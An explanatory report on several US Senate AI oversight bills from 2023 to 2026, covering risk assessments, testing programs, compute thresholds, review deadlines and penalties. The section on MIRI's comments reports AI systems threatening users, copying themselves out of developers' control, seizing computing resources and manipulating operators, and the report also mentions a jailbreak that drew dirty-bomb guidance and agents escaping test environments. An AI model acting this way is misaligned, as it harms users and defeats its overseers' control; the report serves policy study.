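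An electricity company that wanted AI to help operate its grid would have to complete a risk assessment at least 30 days before switching the system on, and update it at least every two years. It would have 90 days from completing the assessment to send the Commerce Department an outline, which could arrive as late as 60 days after the system went live. The secretary of commerce could ask for more information, but the bill would bar the secretary from using a review of these documents to keep a system off the market.

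**Testing standards.** Commerce would write standards for testing critical-impact systems. It would first appoint an advisory committee of up to 15 people from companies, universities, consumer groups and elsewhere, and submit a three-year plan to that committee and to Congress. It would then send each standard to the advisers and seek public comment. Standards would normally take effect between 180 days and a year after Commerce issued them. If Commerce took the full year the bill allows for the plan, the first standard would be unlikely to take effect until 18 months after enactment. The secretary could grant temporary exemptions.

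Once a standard applied, the electricity company would certify to Commerce that its system complied. It could not do so if it should have known, using reasonable care, that the certificate was materially false. The committee changed the heading from "Self-Certification of Compliance" to "Certification of Compliance," but the company would still certify its own compliance.

**Penalties.** Commerce could order a company to fix a violation and, if the remedy was inadequate, fine it up to $300,000 or twice the value of the AI product, whichever was greater. It could ban the company from deploying systems of these kinds only for an intentional violation. The attorney general could go to court to stop breaches of the certification rules.

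### Why the bill would mostly have missed frontier models

The bill covers systems based on the decisions people use them to make. It has no compute threshold or list of dangerous capabilities, so it could cover a small statistical program that rejects rental applications but not the most powerful model in the world if people used that model mainly to write software. A company such as OpenAI would count as a deployer because it operates its chatbot, but the chatbot would not be a high-impact system because OpenAI does not deploy it specifically to make decisions such as who gets a mortgage.

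Developers of underlying models would still have to tell business customers about the data they trained on, the model's size and architecture, its known or reasonably foreseeable risks, and prohibited uses. This information would go to the customer, such as the bank or the electricity company, while Commerce would see the customer's account of its own system. The general provision on fines also names only deployers, although a company that both built and deployed a system would have both sets of duties.

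The original text mentions a "critical-impact foundation model" in a list of topics for risk assessments but never defines the term. (A foundation model is a large model that other products build on.) The committee deleted the phrase. An earlier draft may have treated such models as a separate class, or the phrase may have been a drafting slip.

There is a good case for regulating AI by use, as IBM argued in 2023. People already lose apartments and jobs because of automated decisions, and the size of the model makes little difference to them. Banks and utilities already have regulators who understand their business. But a model can have a dangerous capability before anyone has put it to an official use. The ability to help someone make a pathogen would not by itself bring a model within the bill's classes. The Future of Life Institute made the same general argument about the roadmap, accepting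 rules by use for specialized systems but not for the most advanced general ones.

### What a certificate would have told the government

Commerce would learn from such a certificate only that a named company vouched for a named system under a particular standard. The bill does not require the company to attach its test results, so officials could not tell from the certificate whether the system had passed easily or barely, or whether the company had tested it well.

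The government would get less information as more standards took effect. Commerce could ask follow-up questions about any part of a company's risk assessment until a relevant standard covered that part. After that, the company would no longer have to answer, even if a private standards organization had written the standard. This was presumably meant to spare companies duplicate paperwork, but the government would receive a signed statement instead of an explanation.

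A false certificate gives the government a clear violation to punish, and a manager who has to sign one may ask the engineers harder questions first. Federal car safety regulation includes a government testing program to check certificates, but the Thune–Klobuchar bill had none. The committee added a general power to investigate, including after a report from an outsider, though the provision does not mention subpoenas or access to the system.

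The most useful document would probably have been a company's report that its system did not meet a standard. The company would have had to notify Commerce without undue delay and, within ten days, explain what was wrong, how it had found out, what it had done about it and how it had dealt with the people affected. This incident reporting would have been limited to breaches of standards in a few uses.

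### The Cantwell–Young bill

Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, introduced the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act (S.4178) with Young on April 18, 2024. Three of the four members of Schumer's working group, including Schumer, eventually sponsored it. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) contains both the original text and the committee's replacement.

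The bill would have given the AI Safety Institute a basis in law. In the original version, the institute would measure what AI systems can do and how they fail, run red-team exercises where its director thought them appropriate, and help write voluntary standards. NIST could hire 30 critical technical experts under special pay rules, up from 15. The director could also accept private gifts, subject to ethics rules, which is an odd power for an office that would evaluate products from some of the richest companies in the country.

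The original text says that it gives the director of NIST no new enforcement authority. Its evaluations of AI's effects would rely on "publicly available and voluntarily provided information." A test program would give companies with foundation models "the opportunity to voluntarily test" them, but no developer would have to take part or disclose anything, even if it had a worrying result.

Even so, the bill addressed the dangers of frontier models much more directly than the Thune–Klobuchar bill did. It would have set up testbeds (facilities for repeatable tests) with the Energy Department's national laboratories. The testbeds would have prioritized autonomous cyberattack capabilities and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, using classified facilities if necessary. Officials would also have had to consider models trained mainly on biological sequences, for which Biden's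 order had set a lower threshold.

The law would have added little to what the institute could demand from companies. The institute reached its first testing agreements in August 2024 without a statute. The law would have made it permanent, enlarged its staff and formally connected it to the laboratories with weapons expertise. Supporters could reasonably argue that this was the most Congress would agree to, and that an office with skilled staff and good tests would be a better foundation for later rules than a regulator without them. Voluntary testing also brings in companies that would fight a mandate. But the companies most willing to volunteer are probably not the ones that most need watching, and the bill made no provision for developers that refused.

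### The July 2024 markup

The Commerce Committee approved both bills on July 31, 2024. LegiScan's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) and *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2023) record that each bill was reported favorably with "an amendment in the nature of a substitute," meaning the committee replaced its whole text. The differences between the original and substitute texts give some idea of what members had bargained over.

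The Thune–Klobuchar bill's description of trustworthy AI originally included "fair with harmful bias managed." The new version refers instead to protecting constitutional rights and complying with federal law. Civil rights groups, which had just criticized the roadmap for neglecting bias, saw this as a step backward. The committee also extended the category of high-impact systems to government services, reserved a place for labor unions on the advisory committee, and replaced NIST's recommendations to other agencies with a firmer requirement. The 2023 text let an agency refuse a recommendation if it explained why in writing. The 2024 text required 14 named departments to write their own plans for overseeing high-impact AI within two years.

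The committee's changes to the Cantwell–Young testbeds mostly protected companies and the Energy Department. The secretary of energy would run the program jointly with Commerce, the national laboratories would be paid for their help, and the program would end after seven years. The committee sensibly opened the voluntary tests to companies that build AI agents and robots, but it dropped a list of what the tests should cover. The list had included identifying situations in which models could pose risks and, where officials thought it appropriate, publishing the findings for a general audience.

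A new confidentiality clause would have limited access to a company's confidential material to the company and NIST, and let the company decide what counted as confidential. Read literally, the clause could have kept nuclear specialists at the national laboratories, which the program depended on for classified weapons work, from seeing the material they needed to evaluate a model. Companies had good reasons to want secrecy, since a leaked test result could help a competitor or an attacker. But binding everyone working on the test to the same duty of secrecy would have served that purpose better.

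The committee also changed the bill to bar China from the proposed international coalitions on AI standards until the US Trade Representative found that China was keeping the commitments it made when joining the World Trade Organization, and officials had justified its participation to Congress.

### The end of the Congress

Cantwell formally reported both bills to the Senate on December 18, 2024, 140 days after the committee approved them at its markup and 16 days before that Congress ended. They went onto the Senate calendar as numbers 723 and 725.

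By then, the two bills could realistically pass only as part of legislation that Congress had to pass. Neither was in the annual defense act, which the Senate gave final approval on that same December 18, or in the stopgap spending law that Congress passed later that week.

The House also had its own bill for a statutory AI center, H.R. 9497, so the two chambers would have had to agree on one text. The Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (November 2024) compares that bill with the Cantwell–Young substitute. It points out that, on the first line, the Senate text told "the Director" to establish the institute without specifying which director. This was presumably the head of NIST, but elsewhere in the same bill "Director" meant the head of the National Science Foundation. The wording would be easy to fix, but the chambers still needed to agree on the bigger question of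 who would run what.

It is difficult to say who stopped the bills, because neither had a recorded vote on the Senate floor. Both had bipartisan support. Schumer, who controlled the floor, had put his name on the Cantwell–Young bill, and Thune, who was about to become majority leader, had sponsored the other. But the Senate's leaders did not put either bill ahead of other business in the last weeks of the session, and with so little time left, any opponent could easily delay a bill until the session ended. Both bills expired on January 3, 2025. Republicans took over the Senate that day, and Cruz succeeded Cantwell as chair of the Commerce Committee.

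### The 2026 version

Young and Cantwell revived their proposal in 2026 as S.3952, with Young now the lead sponsor. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), the bill would write NIST's AI center, CAISI (the former Safety Institute), into law and direct it to develop voluntary testing standards. The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Obernolte's bill for the same center had cleared a House committee in June.

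Thune also returned to the subject, negotiating a different bill with Klobuchar and Cruz. Cantwell was not part of those talks. On October 7, 2026, she published a six-point framework that went well beyond the voluntary testing she had sponsored twice.

Under Cantwell's framework, NIST would set standards for frontier models, including for loss of control and for AI agents that escape their test environments. Government and outside testers would examine the models continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance. Systems with dangerous capabilities, or able to improve themselves in ways that might bypass safety controls, would face closer review. Developers would have to report safety incidents. The framework has no legislative text. A committee aide told Roll Call that the senators would work out enforcement when they turned it into a bill, and that penalties could be civil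 or criminal.

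## The Romney group's framework and bill, 2024

While Schumer's group was still writing its roadmap, four other senators sent it a letter proposing an oversight body with a much narrower job. They were Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican; Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat; Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican; and Angus King, an independent from Maine. Reed chaired the Armed Services Committee, and King and Moran sat on the Intelligence Committee. They sought only to stop the most advanced models from helping anyone build weapons of mass destruction or carry out serious cyberattacks. In December 2024 they turned the plan into a bill, S.5616, that would have let an office in the Commerce Department forbid the release of a model.

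### Why only weapons and cyberattacks

The group set out its plan on April 16, 2024, in a letter to Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young with a short framework attached. The Office of Senator Jack Reed (2024) published both. The group acknowledged worries about disinformation, fraud, bias, privacy, elections and jobs, and presented its plan as an addition to proposals on those subjects. The plan focused on four "extreme risks": the development of biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons.

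Most of the senators' evidence was warnings about the future. Rick Stevens, a senior scientist at Argonne National Laboratory, had told a Senate committee that a small group working in secret with sufficiently powerful AI tools could develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat. The most concrete example came from the writer Matt Korda, who had tricked a public chatbot into explaining how to build a dirty bomb. Korda noted that the information in the first answers was widely available online, though further questions produced more precise answers. The senators conceded that a dedicated person could already find much of this information, but they worried about a single tool that would put it together for people with no training.

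When the senators wrote the bill, they added radiological weapons to the framework's list of four risks. These weapons include dirty bombs, which scatter radioactive material with ordinary explosives.

There were good practical reasons for a short list. Republicans and Democrats disagree about what counts as bias or disinformation, but almost everyone in Congress would agree that a chatbot should not help terrorists. The government also knows things about nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens that AI companies do not, so its officials could check what a company could not. The list would also have restrained the regulator, because an official who disliked a model's political answers would have had no grounds for holding the model back.

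The framework covered only models "that are still yet to be developed," according to the Office of Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, supported regulating that early. His reasons, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024), were that AI advances faster than governments make policy, that nobody can reliably predict what a new system will be able to do, and that models spread quickly after release. A government that waited for proven harm would therefore almost certainly act too late. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat in the House with a computer science degree, shared the concern but was less ready to legislate. He told Roll Call that he and his colleagues were still gathering data on how to stop a model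 from giving instructions for a better chemical or biological weapon.

The senators asked for comments by May 17. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI systems smarter than people, replied that day. MIRI welcomed the framework but thought it left out the danger that a model might do harm on its own, even when its user meant well. The framework's four risks all involve a person misusing a model.

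MIRI first discussed Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users in 2023 although Microsoft did not intend it to. Developers understand little about how such models work internally, so they cannot reliably predict how one will behave in a new situation. Such failures had been minor because the models were weak. OpenAI and Anthropic already listed more serious possibilities in their safety policies, such as a model copying itself out of the company's control, attacking other computers to get resources, or manipulating its operators.

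Whether Congress accepts this argument affects when the government needs to look at a model. A check just before release makes sense if the danger is misuse, provided the company has protected the model from thieves until then. But a model whose own behavior is the danger may do harm during training or in-house use, before any such check. MIRI therefore wanted a model's ability to act on its own to be tested throughout development.

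The senators could answer that the government had no good test to require. MIRI itself said that testing for autonomy is much harder than testing for misuse. A misuse test can check whether a person with the model's help can complete a particular dangerous task, but an autonomy test has to find everything the model can do. MIRI thought this was a reason to do the research before building more capable models. The senators kept their narrow list in December, adding only radiological weapons. Later proposals went further, and the framework Cantwell published in October 2026 included loss of control.

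### Hardware, development and release

The framework would have given the oversight entity a role at three points in a model's life, starting with the hardware. Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power for AI would have had to report big purchases or heavy use, and to identify and vet their customers, especially foreign ones. These reports would have been valuable because they did not depend on the developer, which would still have needed to get chips from a supplier even if it did not disclose a training run.

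Developers would also have to notify the entity before starting to train a frontier model. The framework defined this as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations that was either general-purpose or intended for a sensitive field such as bioengineering. Developers would have to build in safeguards against the four risks and follow cybersecurity standards to prevent the model from being stolen or leaked. The senators wrote only that developers "could be required" to report regularly on their safeguards and security.

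A developer would have to undergo an evaluation and obtain a license before releasing a model. The license's tier would determine how widely the developer could share the model. A developer might publish a low-risk model for anyone to download, but offer a riskier one only to vetted customers or for limited public use.

The tiers dealt with a problem that Blumenthal and Hawley had left open: what to do about models with public weights, whose copies a developer cannot monitor or recall. MIRI added that training a model to refuse dangerous requests can be undone cheaply and quickly, so the government should judge a model with public weights as if it had no such training. Under tiered licenses, the same model could be safe enough for a company to offer online but too dangerous for its weights to be published.

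### Four possible homes for the oversight entity

The framework gave a reason for each of its four options.

An **interagency body** would be modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of departments chaired by the Treasury that reviews foreign purchases of American companies for national security risks. It would bring together specialists on the four risks who are scattered across the government, such as nuclear weapons experts at the Department of Energy and pathogen experts at the health department. But the work is usually a side job for a committee's members, and few of these departments have many people who understand how to test an AI model.

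The Commerce Department already had two useful agencies. NIST could measure what models do, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on advanced chips, knew how to investigate companies. But a large part of Commerce's job is promoting American business, which may make it reluctant to hold back a leading American product. The Brookings commentary *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* later argued for building on Commerce's existing AI Safety Institute by giving it permanent legal authority, enough money and well-paid, nonpartisan technical staff.

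The Energy Department runs the national laboratories, owns some of the world's fastest computers and has handled nuclear secrets for decades. It could test a model's knowledge of weapons without revealing the right answers to the company or to the testers' colleagues. But it has little experience deciding whether a commercial product may go on sale. When Blumenthal and Hawley chose the department for their 2025 bill, Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* predicted that putting approvals inside an energy agency would draw scrutiny from both industry and civil liberties advocates.

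The senators' argument for creating a new agency was that frontier models pose new risks that fit no existing agency's jurisdiction. A new agency could also hire people who weren't already committed to another agency's mission. But it would be the slowest and most expensive option, and senators who dislike new bureaucracies would have had an easy reason to vote against it.

The framework did not mention the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies as hosts, although both know a great deal about these threats. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for licensing frontier developers, said legal restrictions on how those agencies deal with Americans would make it hard for them to work with American AI companies. It accepted a CFIUS-like body as one option and suggested funding the regulator with fees from the companies, as the FDA does.

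The roadmap in May left the question open. In June, Romney told Roll Call that his proposal was unlikely to pass that year "because we move as slow as molasses," particularly before an election. He and his colleagues wrote a bill over the following months, and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, joined them as a sponsor.

The group chose the Commerce Department and adopted parts of the other options. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the department within 180 days. The president would have nominated an under secretary with national security experience to run it, subject to Senate confirmation. Eight agencies, including the Energy Department, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, would each have lent the office at least one employee for at least a year.

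The office could hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules on appointment, pay and dismissal, which would help it compete for engineers whom AI companies pay far more than the government does. This limit applied only to these special hires. The bill required expertise in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics, but did not name chemistry. It authorized $50 million for the office without specifying how many years the money had to last.

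### Which models the bill covered

The bill kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. It would cover a model above that threshold if the model was general-purpose, or if its developer had designed it to produce outputs about biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities.

The bill mentions biology, but it would have covered a specialized biological model only if the model also exceeded 10^26 operations. Biden's order set a much lower threshold for such models, so a small model that could help design a pathogen would have fallen under the order's reporting rules but outside the bill, even though biological weapons were one of the bill's main concerns.

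MIRI had warned in May that any fixed compute threshold would become outdated. It estimated that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of capability about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a company could match a model that once took 10^26 operations with about an eighth as many. MIRI wanted the regulator to be able to change the threshold quickly. Under the bill, the commerce secretary would recommend a new definition to Congress at least every two years, but changing it would take another law. The bill would still have covered the largest models, but a compute threshold works only if the largest models are also the most dangerous.

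A model also had to be "accessible to users in the United States." This phrase was presumably meant to cover foreign companies that sell to Americans. Read literally, though, it would exclude a model before release, when nobody outside the company can use it. A court would probably reject that reading, because it would make a review before release impossible. A company that trained a model purely for its own use would have a better argument that the bill did not apply.

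The bill defined "developer" broadly. The term included anyone who "fine-tunes" a covered model, meaning anyone who trains a finished model further, often to adapt it to a particular task. If a large company published the weights of a covered model and a startup with ten employees fine-tuned it to draft legal contracts, the startup would be a developer. It would have to run the government's test and send in the results before selling its version. There is a safety reason to cover fine-tuning, because it can remove a model's safeguards. But the bill contained no exemption for minor changes, even though its sponsors had promised that their rules would apply only to the most advanced models and would not keep out new companies.

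### The test that developers would give themselves

The office would have a year to write standards for red-teaming and for protecting models against the listed risks during training. These could include rules about training data, such as leaving out material on making pathogens more infectious. CISA would lead work on cybersecurity standards to protect model weights. Developers would have to follow both sets of standards and report how they did so.

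The office would also design a test for developers to run on their own models before release. The Office of Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* calls it a "take-home test." The developer would send the results to the proposed office with written notice that it wanted to release the model. Officials would then assess the results against a standard scoring guide and decide whether the developer had done enough to prevent dangerous outputs.

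The test would compare the model's abilities with what the bill called baseline risk, a measure of how far a person could get toward one of the listed weapons or a cyberattack without a covered model's help. For example, if people without special training could plan a dangerous laboratory procedure correctly 5 times in 100 using a search engine and textbooks, and 20 times in 100 with the new model's help, the model would add 15 successes in 100. A model that only repeated what was in the textbooks would add nothing, which would address the common complaint that chatbots tell people what they could have looked up anyway.

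The definition's weakness is that it excludes only covered models from the baseline, so the comparison could include help from any AI model below the threshold. As those smaller models improved, the baseline would rise and a new covered model would seem to add less risk. In the example, if people with a small, freely available model succeeded 18 times in 100, the new model would add only 2 successes. This fairly measures the harm from releasing one more model, but the office could keep approving models while the total danger grew, because it would have no power over the smaller models that had raised the baseline.

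The bill also left the office to decide whether to judge a model by how much it helped experts or beginners. A model might help a trained biologist a great deal and a beginner not at all, or the reverse, so this choice could determine whether the model passed.

MIRI had asked for outside audits because AI companies "should not be responsible for grading their own homework." The bill partly met this demand. Government officials would design the tests and judge the results, but the company would run the tests unsupervised. Supervision matters because the results depend heavily on how hard the tester tries. MIRI pointed out that scientists did not know how to tell whether they had found everything a model could do. A company that tried only the obvious prompts might honestly report that its model was harmless, when a determined attacker could get it to do much more.

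During a review, the office could demand any additional materials it considered necessary, which might have included access to the model, although the bill did not mention government-run tests. Having developers test their own models would have been quicker and would have avoided sending copies of valuable models to government computers, where spies might try to steal them.

### A refused model, day by day

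A hypothetical company has used 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the threshold, to train a general-purpose model that it wants to sell in the United States. It runs the test and submits its results and its notice. The office does not have to review every model, but it reviews this one and finds the safeguards inadequate. The table shows what happens if each step takes as long as the bill allows and the company always responds the same day.

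| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The office accepts the company's notice |
| 90 | The office finishes its review |
| 95 | The office prohibits release, and the company asks for a second review |
| 185 | The office finishes the second review |
| 190 | The office refuses again, and the company appeals to the secretary of commerce |
| 280 | The secretary confirms or changes the decision |

The total is 90 + 5 + 90 + 5 + 90 = 280 days, or a little over nine months. It could be longer in practice, because the first 90 days would start only when the office accepted the notice, and the bill set no deadline for accepting it. The company would also need time to fix the model between reviews. But the office would have to give second reviews priority and explain any refusal in writing. A company that thought the refusal was wrong could apparently skip the second review and go straight to the secretary,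 which would reduce the total to 185 days.

The under secretary could prohibit a model only by notifying the company within five days of completing the review. If the office did nothing for 95 days, the company could put the model on the market, so a missed deadline would favor the company. Hassan's office describes this as "a presumption of approval." The phrase does not appear in the bill, but it fits the design.

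The sponsors cited CFIUS as their model for these reviews. CFIUS has similar time limits, with two stages of 45 days each, but only the president can block a deal it has examined. Under S.5616, an under secretary could have blocked a model, and the highest official with a guaranteed role in the appeal was the commerce secretary. The bill did not mention the courts, so a company that lost its appeal would probably have had to rely on the general law that lets people challenge federal agencies' decisions.

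### Could a company release the model during the review?

The sponsors described a 90-day window for review before deployment, so they clearly expected companies to wait, but the bill did not require them to. Its ban on release applied only to a model "that has been prohibited from deployment" by the under secretary, and during the first review there would not yet be a prohibition. A developer had to run the test, send in the results and notify the office before release, but the bill did not say how far in advance. Read on its own, the text would have let a company release a model the day after sending its notice.

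If the office then refused the model on day 95, the company would presumably have to withdraw it, since the bill counted providing access to a model as deployment. Withdrawal would work for a model on the company's own servers, although customers would already have used it for three months. It would do little about a model whose weights the company had published.

The bill let the secretary set timelines for the notice and testing requirements, so a rule requiring notice at least 95 days before release would have closed this gap. But the most important protection in the bill would then have depended on a regulation that a later secretary could change. Merger law avoids this problem by forbidding companies to complete a deal until the waiting period ends. Once the office had refused a model, the ban would have been clear and would have stayed in force during the second review and the appeal.

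The penalties also had a gap. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to 10 years, and the office would have to fine any other breach up to $1 million a day. But the office could prohibit a model only after reviewing it, and could start a review only after receiving a notice. A company that never sent a notice could therefore release a dangerous model without risking the prison term. It would still face the daily fines, and the attorney general could ask a court to stop it.

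### What the senators changed between April and December

*AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which compares five plans for governing AI, points out that the framework set no penalties. The bill added severe ones, but most of its other changes favored the companies.

| Subject | Framework, April 2024 | S.5616, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | A license first, with tiers for how widely the developer may share the model | Notice and test results, after which the office may prohibit release |
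| Start of training | Developer notifies the oversight entity | No notice |
| Computing power | Sellers and cloud companies report large purchases or usage | Owners of very large data centers report their name and the location |
| Know-your-customer rules | All customers, with most attention to foreign ones | Foreign customers only |
| Risks | Biological, chemical, cyber, nuclear | The same, plus radiological |

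Under the framework's licensing system, a model would have stayed unreleased until officials approved it, however slow the office was. The bill replaced licenses with a power to prohibit deployment, so an office with too few engineers would have let models through. The bill also dropped the framework's tiers. It defined deployment as giving anyone outside the company access to the model, and it gave the office no express power to allow sales to vetted hospitals while forbidding a public download. Officials would have had to block all outside access, allow all of it, or negotiate informally with the developer.

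Because the bill dropped the notice before training, the office might not have learned about a model until its developer was ready to sell it. The bill did not require anyone to report a training run, but the office could have learned something earlier from developers' reports on how they were following the red-teaming and security standards. The definition of a developer included a company taking steps to start a training run.

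From the data center reports, the office would have learned that a company owned a very large data center in Iowa, for example, but not what it was training there or for whom. Sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing would still have had to collect foreign customers' names and locations and report transactions that might threaten national security. An American company's purchase of 100,000 chips from an American seller would not have triggered any report.

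The sponsors did not explain these changes in their announcement. Moran said the group had received feedback from the technology industry and government, which may partly explain them. Notice before training was probably also hard to defend in a bill about misuse, because the only outsiders who could misuse a model still in training are thieves, and the bill addressed theft separately through its cybersecurity standards. MIRI's argument about models that act on their own would have been a reason to keep the notice.

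### Objections from industry and the free-market groups

IBM had opposed licensing since the first Blumenthal hearing, and it repeated its opposition while the Romney group was working on its bill. Roll Call reports that Chris Padilla, IBM's vice president for government affairs, wanted the government to hold developers and users liable in court for the harm they cause. He also argued that publishing models openly makes them safer because a large community of developers can look for dangers, as they do with the Linux operating system.

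Liability works better for ordinary harms than for the ones in the Romney plan. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, the damages could be many times what any company could pay, and the victims might never be able to prove that the model had contributed. The comparison with Linux is also weak, because a programmer can read Linux's code line by line, but nobody can read a model's billions of weights that way. IBM's argument that open models benefit researchers and small companies was stronger, and the framework's tiers would have protected those benefits by letting developers publish low-risk models.

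Free-market groups argued that licenses protect large companies and help China catch up. Americans for Prosperity's *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI* argued along these lines after the 2023 hearing, and the R Street Institute warned Congress in 2024 against trapping innovators in a "regulatory cage." These were general arguments, not replies to the Romney group. The narrow scope of S.5616 addresses part of them, since a company that can pay for a run of 10^26 operations can also pay for one test. A startup that fine-tunes another company's model is a much better example of the burden these groups feared.

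The point about China applies more strongly to the delays. A leading model can lose its advantage within months, so a 280-day delay would have seriously hurt a company whose model the office had refused by mistake. In theory, the bill would have covered a Chinese developer that published its weights for Americans to download, but the office could hardly have enforced a fine in China.

The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024) took the opposite view, that the bill would provide a great deal of security "at little or no cost to innovation." The group, which lobbied for AI safety laws, based this on the 90-day deadline and the presumption of approval. Its view is fair for companies whose models the office either did not review or approved quickly. But it does not account for the 95 days that a company might have to wait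 even for an approval, if the regulations required it to wait.

It was also uncertain whether the office could do the job. Narayanan and colleagues at CSET examined what would have to be true for the framework to work, without judging whether it was a good idea. They found that four of the five plans they compared depended on the government having enough technical talent, and they doubted it would without the political will to recruit and keep people. The bill's 50 special hires were a partial answer, and more than the 30 experts that the Cantwell–Young bill would have allowed NIST. Narayanan and colleagues also warned that any license system has to avoid making approval too difficult for less established companies.

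A company could also have gone to court. Publishing a model's weights may count as speech, and judges are suspicious of laws that require an official's permission to publish. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) examines this problem for laws that would require approval before a model's release, and concludes that effective rules are possible but must be drafted carefully to survive in court. S.5616 had some features that help in such cases, including a short list of dangers, fixed deadlines and written reasons for a refusal. It did not mention review by a judge, and that omission would have been harder to defend.

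### Fifteen days before the end of the Congress

Romney introduced S.5616 on December 19, 2024, with Reed, Moran, King and Hassan as cosponsors. Cantwell had reported her committee's two AI bills to the Senate the day before. The parliamentarian referred Romney's bill to the Commerce Committee, which had no realistic chance to consider it with 15 days left in the Congress. *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, an entry in the American Institute of Physics's list of science bills, gives the introduction as the bill's only action. The bill expired on January 3, 2025, the day Romney retired from the Senate.

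Romney presented the bill as a starting point for discussion with the next Congress and the incoming Trump administration. The Center for AI Policy also accepted that the bill had come too late to pass and called it a blueprint for 2025. Nobody appears to have reintroduced it, although its four other sponsors stayed in the Senate. The Trump administration revoked Biden's executive order on AI on its first day in office.

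The proposal to let the government stop a model's release returned in a different bill, a draft by Senate negotiators that *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described in September 2026. The draft would also override state AI laws and make AI companies legally responsible for taking care to avoid harm.

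## The Hawley–Blumenthal bill for mandatory testing at the Energy Department, 2025

Nearly nine months after the Romney group's bill expired, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S.2938. It would create a testing program in the Energy Department and bar companies from releasing a very large model unless they took part. Republicans now held the Senate, so Hawley was the lead sponsor.

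Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025), the first report on the bill, linked it to the two senators' 2023 licensing framework. That framework combined an oversight body with a private right to sue, which Hawley split into separate bills in 2025. The day after he introduced S.2938, Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced a bill that would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue their makers, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). S.2938 does not itself require licensing, though the Energy Department might later recommend it to Congress.

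### Which models and developers it covers

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. Unlike the Romney group's bill, it does not require the model to be general-purpose or built for a sensitive field, so it would cover a weather-forecasting model trained above that threshold.

The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after a joint resolution approving it became law. That requires both chambers and normally the president's signature, and the bill provides no fast track. The requirement would keep a secretary from lowering the threshold alone to cover small developers, but the threshold could also become badly outdated during the program's seven-year life. MIRI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months. At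 that rate, after seven years a company could match a model that once took 10^26 operations using roughly 1,400 times fewer, and the bill would not cover the new model.

The duties apply to anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or "substantially modifies" such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. The word "substantially" would spare some of the startups that the Romney group's bill would have covered for any fine-tuning, although S.2938 does not specify how much modification is substantial. A company becomes a covered developer as soon as it takes steps to begin a training run.

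### What a developer would have to do

A covered developer would have to take part in the program and supply, on request, any material the secretary needs to run the program. This could include the system's code, training data and weights, the software people use to access it, and details of its architecture and training. With the weights and code, officials could run a model themselves without the safeguards in the company's public product, and study its internal workings. The Romney group's bill had not made clear whether officials could get access to the model at all.

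Developers could not release a covered model, including by publishing its weights, while out of compliance with these duties. The fine for breaking either the duties or the ban is at least $1 million a day, which was the maximum in the Romney group's bill. A company that answered a request 30 days late would therefore owe at least $30 million, even if the delay was an honest mistake and the model was harmless. The bill includes no prison term and does not specify who would impose the fine or how a company could contest it.

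The ban on release would also start too early. It would apply on enactment, but the secretary would then have 90 days to set up the program. Until the program was set up, nobody could take part in it. A court would presumably not fine anyone for that, but delaying the ban would have avoided the question.

### What the testers would do

The program would offer "standardized and classified testing" to measure how likely a model is to cause what the bill calls an adverse AI incident. Its methods would have to be at least as good as the jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) expected in the real world, and its red teams would need expertise comparable to that of sophisticated attackers. This would be a big improvement on the Romney group's unsupervised "take-home test."

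The program would also arrange independent outside assessments and "blind model evaluations," as far as feasible. The bill does not define a blind evaluation, but presumably the evaluators would not know whose model they were testing. These assessments would be classified, although the bill lists "transparency" as one of their purposes. The developer would receive a formal report on the risks and safety measures that the testers found, and officials would recommend ways to contain those risks.

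The public would probably see much less, because the bill does not require anything to be published. Blumenthal nonetheless promised in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, that the program would provide "the public with the information necessary" to benefit from AI while avoiding many of its pitfalls. Developers would have to report incidents that happen outside the testing only if the secretary asked.

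### A test that nobody can fail

The bill sets no standard that a model has to meet. Suppose the red team finds that a new model can plan a working attack on an electricity network in eight attempts out of ten, and the department's report recommends safeguards. The company could change nothing and release the model the next day. It would still have complied with the bill, because it took part in the testing and handed over what the secretary asked for. Under the Romney group's bill, officials could have prohibited the release.

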